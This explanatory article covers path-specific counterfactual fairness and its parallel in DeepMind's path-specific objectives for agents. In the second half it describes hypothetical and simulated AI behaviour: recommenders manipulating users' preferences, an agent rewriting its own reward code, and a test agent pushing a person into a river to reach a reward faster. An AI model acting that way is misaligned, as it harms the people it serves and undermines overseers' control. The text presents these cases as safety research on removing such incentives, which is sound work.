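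Nilforoshan and colleagues offer a partial reply, which is to consider changing how the decision-maker perceives the person. For example, an experimenter can change only the name on a job application. This works well for the direct arrow in the Berkeley case, where the question is whether the college would have treated the same file differently. It does not help with marital status in the Adult data. To correct a particular woman's prediction, the method needs to establish whether she would have married if she had been a man, and changing the name on a form does not show that.

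### Unfairness on a fair path

Another objection is that a predictor can move unfairness onto a path that everyone considers fair. Chiappa co-wrote the paper that shows this, *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022).

In their example, a program learns to score CVs from scores that human reviewers gave. Degrees in maths and statistics are equally valuable, and both merit a 5. The reviewers unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of mathematicians, and women make up 80% of statisticians. The program sees the degree but not the applicant's sex, so the best it can do is predict the average score for each degree:

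maths: 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6

statistics: 5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 4.4

The program penalises statistics because more women study it. If 80% of men choose maths and 80% of women choose statistics, the average prediction is 5.36 for men and 4.64 for women. Sex therefore has an effect of 0.72 on the prediction through degree, although it had no effect through degree on the reviewers' own scores.

To measure this, Ashurst and colleagues define the path-specific introduced effect. For a chosen set of paths, with Y the recorded outcome and Ŷ the prediction,

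introduced effect = |PSE on Ŷ| − |PSE on Y|

which here is 0.72 − 0 = 0.72. The overall gap between men and women actually shrinks, from 2 points to 0.72, so a check of the total gap would suggest an improvement. The reviewers' bias is not essential to the example either. If they instead rewarded coding experience, and more men had it, the program would still penalise statistics.

Ashurst and colleagues apply the warning to both FIO and Chiappa's method, but the two behave differently in this example. In a linear model, FIO in effect leaves sex out, and the scores are again 5.6 and 4.4. Chiappa's method keeps sex in the model, and a correct model attributes the reviewers' bias to the direct arrow and gives both degrees equal value. Setting sex to "male" then gives everyone a 6, with no effect passing through degree. Ashurst and colleagues say only that methods without training constraints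 "might still carry some risk". One such risk is that the records misstate some people's sex. Degree then helps to predict their true sex, so the model again attributes part of the bias to degree.

Yes-or-no decisions create a larger problem, as another of their examples shows. Suppose that 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test, that sex affects the result only through choice of degree, and that men and women choose degrees in the same proportions as before. The pass rates of men and women then differ by 0.012. Predicted probabilities preserve this gap. But a program that must predict "pass" or "fail", and is scored on how often it is right, will predict "pass" for every maths graduate and "fail" for every statistics graduate, which widens the gap to 0.6. Chiappa's correction would not remove this effect, because it leaves the path through degree unchanged.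 Under her definition, a path is corrected only if it is unfair, regardless of whether the effect along it has grown.

Measuring introduced effects usually requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact equations, so the check depends on the same knowledge as the correction.

### Images and language models

Chiappa's experiments used small tables with a few columns. *SPARC*, by Tian, He and colleagues, extends path-specific counterfactual fairness to medical images, mainly chest X-rays. They treat the effect of sex on the image as fair when it passes through the diagnosis and as unfair when it is direct. To remove the direct effect without computing counterfactuals, they train one network to mask parts of the image and another to guess the patient's sex from the masked image and the true diagnosis. If the second network does no better than chance, the masked image carries no information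 about sex beyond what the diagnosis explains. They prove that this condition is enough to remove the direct effect.

On CheXpert, a set of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, the method reduced the gap between the sexes in the share of sick patients correctly identified from 5.05 to 0.98 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed, from 85.87% to 85.80%. On another X-ray dataset, MIMIC-CXR, the gap fell from 5.10 to 2.02 points and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. These are group statistics, although Tian and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which they could calculate the direct effect. The method treats the recorded diagnosis as legitimate, so if doctors underdiagnose women, it preserves the path that carries this bias.

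Other successors address different settings. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* extends the definition to decisions with more than two options and to their later consequences. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) works with data that several organisations hold separately and notes that full causal graphs are rarely available. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) measures harm along chosen paths by simulating interventions and adds a sensitivity analysis.

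Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) pursue the same aim for language models in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*. Their method extracts the relevant concepts from the text, relates them to a reference population and a causal diagram, and removes the effects the user selects. The user can keep a path if the task justifies it, a justification the legal literature calls business necessity. They tested the method with four language models in three settings based on real population data, and on a synthetic dataset where the true causal effects are known. Their guarantee that the method removes all discriminatory effects applies to the population model, and only if the causal assumptions hold.

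## What connects it to DeepMind's path-specific objectives for agents?

Chiappa's method removes the influence of a person's sex on a decision along certain causal paths. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford have applied the same approach to agents, programs that choose actions to earn a reward. They remove the influence of an agent's action on its reward along certain paths, so that the agent gains nothing by, for example, manipulating the people it serves. Their method builds on a theory of incentives from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which also covers counterfactual fairness.

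### Incentives in a causal graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. Arrows into a decision node come from whatever the agent observes before deciding. A policy is a rule for turning these observations into a decision. Adding a policy and equations for the other variables turns the diagram into a structural causal model, which can be used to work out counterfactuals in the usual way. Everitt and colleagues ask what all optimal policies, those with the highest expected reward, have in common.

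In one of their examples, a university trains a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a person attends, and the school affects their education and therefore their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. An optimal program can ignore gender, but it has to use the high school, so a change in an applicant's race could change the prediction. Race therefore has what they call a response incentive. Write D for the decision and ε for the values of the noise terms. A policy responds to a variable X if

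D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

for some ε and some value x that an intervention gives to X. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

They prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. A causal path from the attribute to the decision is not enough by itself. In the example, gender has such a path because it is an input to the program, but an optimal program need not use it. Every optimal program is unfair with respect to race, however. The university could withhold the high school from the program, but this would reduce accuracy, and an optimal program might instead use another input if it correlated with race.

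Like counterfactual fairness, the theorem counts every path from the attribute, including paths that many people would consider fair. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) raise this problem in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a forerunner of the 2021 paper. In their example, a program predicts car accidents from a person's address, which race influences, though one might argue that address is reasonable to use. They cite Chiappa's definition as a refinement that allows for such cases, and leave a path-specific response incentive to future work. Everitt and colleagues (2021) also leave it to future work, this time citing Nabi and Shpitser and another group for path-specific effects.

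Response incentives concern what influences the agent's decision, whereas an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when influencing that variable is a means to more reward. Suppose a program recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the program can earn more reward by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

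To test for this incentive, write U for the total reward and U_{X_d} for the reward if X took the value it would have had under another decision d, while everything else followed from the actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, and Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive corresponds to Pearl's indirect effect of the decision on the reward through X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive version in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. They imagine the agent making its decision twice, once with effects only through X and once with all the other effects. The incentive exists if the first decision makes a difference to the reward. This is possible in a diagram exactly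 when a causal path runs from the decision through X to the reward.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had no influence

Nobody can stop posts from affecting opinions, so removing the incentive means changing the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a general way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example, because it may be unethical to rank them. Another is the code that calculates the reward, because an agent that rewrote it could also delete any penalty for doing so. Leaving the delicate part out of the reward is not enough, since the agent can still use it as a means to something else.

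Write Z for the delicate state, a for an action and ā for a default action. Simplifying their notation, the path-specific objective is

U_a(Z_ā) − U_ā

This has the same form as Pearl's direct effect. The first term is the total reward if the agent takes action a but the delicate state develops as it would have under ā. It includes effects through the rest of the environment. The calculation also assumes a policy for the agent's later actions. The second term is the same for every a, so it does not affect which action is best.

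The agent loses its incentive to control Z because Z_ā does not depend on a. An action's effect on the real delicate state does not change the action's score. In the graph for this objective, no path leads from the action to Z, so the condition for an instrumental control incentive is not met.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate what would happen to the delicate state under a trusted default policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
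- **State baseline:** assume a rule for how the delicate state changes by itself.
- **Fixed state:** assume that it stays as it is now.

The estimate must not depend on anything the action affects, or the incentive returns. Several earlier safety proposals are special cases of this approach. For example, Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which amounts to holding the state fixed.

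### An ice-cream and a recommender

In a small test environment, an agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. Pushing has no effect on the reward. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific agent is trained with a fixed baseline, which scores its options as if the person stayed on the path whatever it did. Under this scoring, pushing doesn't clear the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. With these payoffs, pushing first and then taking the long way would also earn 1, so the agent needs at least a slight preference for earlier rewards to avoid pushing.

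In this case the designers could penalise pushing. A penalty of 11 would bring the ordinary agent's total down to −1. The method is meant for situations where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

The path-specific agent still reacts to what actually happened, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for pushing.

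Their second experiment uses an existing simulation of a recommender system, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and they visit more often when the recommendations suit them. Neural networks learn to predict what users will click on, and every ten steps copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This selection favours networks that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but treated loyalty to the platform as something the recommender may legitimately build. They calculated the networks' scores as if preferences had followed the baseline.

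Over 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely dropped, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted, because removing the incentive to change them does not prevent change as a side effect. Even random recommendations caused some drift, since these simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing them the same topics.

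The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves amid many influences. But they see no way to prove stability in general, and they note that the earlier proposals also depend on it. If the content a user finds most interesting is also radicalising, a recommender can radicalise that user just by recommending what interests them.

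Impact measures, which penalise an agent when the delicate state departs from a baseline, address side effects directly. Carey (2024) compares them with path-specific objectives in a doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. If political activists are using a platform to radicalise people, a recommender with an impact measure has a reason to counteract them, but a path-specific recommender does not. However, the impact measure also gives the recommender an incentive to control users' opinions, which a path-specific objective removes.

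### The two methods compared

Both methods put a baseline value in along the forbidden paths and keep the real value everywhere else. They differ in what they apply this to:

| | Chiappa's correction | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | A person's sensitive attribute | An agent's action |
| What it protects | A decision about that person | A delicate part of the environment |
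| Baseline | A reference value, such as "male" | A default action or policy, or an assumed course for the delicate state |
| When the correction happens | At prediction, after ordinary training | During training, through the reward |
| Result if the causal model is right | The attribute no longer affects the decision along unfair paths | The agent has no incentive to control the delicate state, but may still affect it |

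The most important difference is that Chiappa's correction removes an effect, while a path-specific objective removes only the agent's motive to cause it. The agent version also avoids the philosophical objection to counterfactuals that switch a person's sex or race, because an agent could have taken another action.

The effects are harder to measure for agents, though. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* when controlled experiments can measure an effect along chosen paths. The difficulty arises when a permitted path and a forbidden one start together and then split. In Chiappa's linear model, the fair and unfair paths separate as soon as they leave the sensitive attribute. But an agent's action changes the rest of the environment, which then affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. Computing the objective requires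 the environment to respond to the real action along one path and to the default action along the other, which no experiment can arrange. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that, beyond a single time step, the effects are identifiable only with further assumptions, which designers can build into a simulation. Carey adds that Carroll and colleagues (2022) found natural assumptions that make it possible to infer the relevant clicks from real users' behaviour.

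Both methods also need a known causal graph and someone to label its paths. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and they call the choice of what counts as delicate "a complicated ethical decision".

With agents, the graph also depends on what counts as the agent. Carey illustrates this with a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, it has an instrumental control incentive over the future state of its environment, because its actions affect that state and the state affects its reward. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, the incentive disappears, because the future state does not affect the estimate. The program behaves identically in both cases, so the absence of an incentive in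 a diagram is weak reassurance unless there is a good reason to draw the diagram that way.

### Did one method lead to the other?

The published record does not show that path-specific objectives came from Chiappa's work. Farquhar and colleagues neither cite nor thank her. They take the definition of a path-specific effect directly from Pearl, and the conditions for measuring one from Avin and colleagues. They also cite a 2018 medical paper by Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, who chose policies according to their effects along particular paths. That paper is the closest link to fairness research in the reference list, because Nabi and Shpitser also devised FIO, a rival to Chiappa's method.

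Farquhar and colleagues credit the idea of an agent that ignores some of its own effects to a 2016 post by Taylor, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Taylor already proposed filling in the ignored channel with what would have happened under a default decision, two years before Chiappa and Gillam's preprint. Farquhar and colleagues extend the proposal to several time steps, distinguish delicate from robust parts of the environment, and compare ways of choosing the baseline.

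Carey and Everitt knew Chiappa's work. They cited it in 2020 and thanked her for feedback in their 2020 and 2021 papers. With her and Ashurst, they also wrote the paper on introduced unfairness, which appeared in the same year as path-specific objectives. She may have influenced them in conversation, but they do not say so in their later accounts. Carey's thesis contains a revised version of *Agent Incentives*, titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. There, Carey credits Farquhar and colleagues for path-specific objectives and relates the idea to other safety proposals. Chiappa's Berkeley example appears in a separate chapter, as background on fairness. However, Carey suggests that comparing standards for fairness with standards for controllable AI could lead to general principles of safe design.

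Everitt, Fox and colleagues also touch on both subjects in the Working Group's post. They mention path-specific objectives as a suggested method for ethical recommenders, and write that gender should not influence hiring, "at least not along particular paths". They do not say that either idea came from the other. The evidence is therefore consistent with two separate applications of Pearl's idea by researchers who were in contact.

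That contact had a clearer effect on fairness research. Ashurst and colleagues borrowed from influence diagrams, representing a predictor as a decision and its training loss as the reward. Carey credits them with establishing the path-specific incentive criterion that the 2020 and 2021 papers had left to future work.
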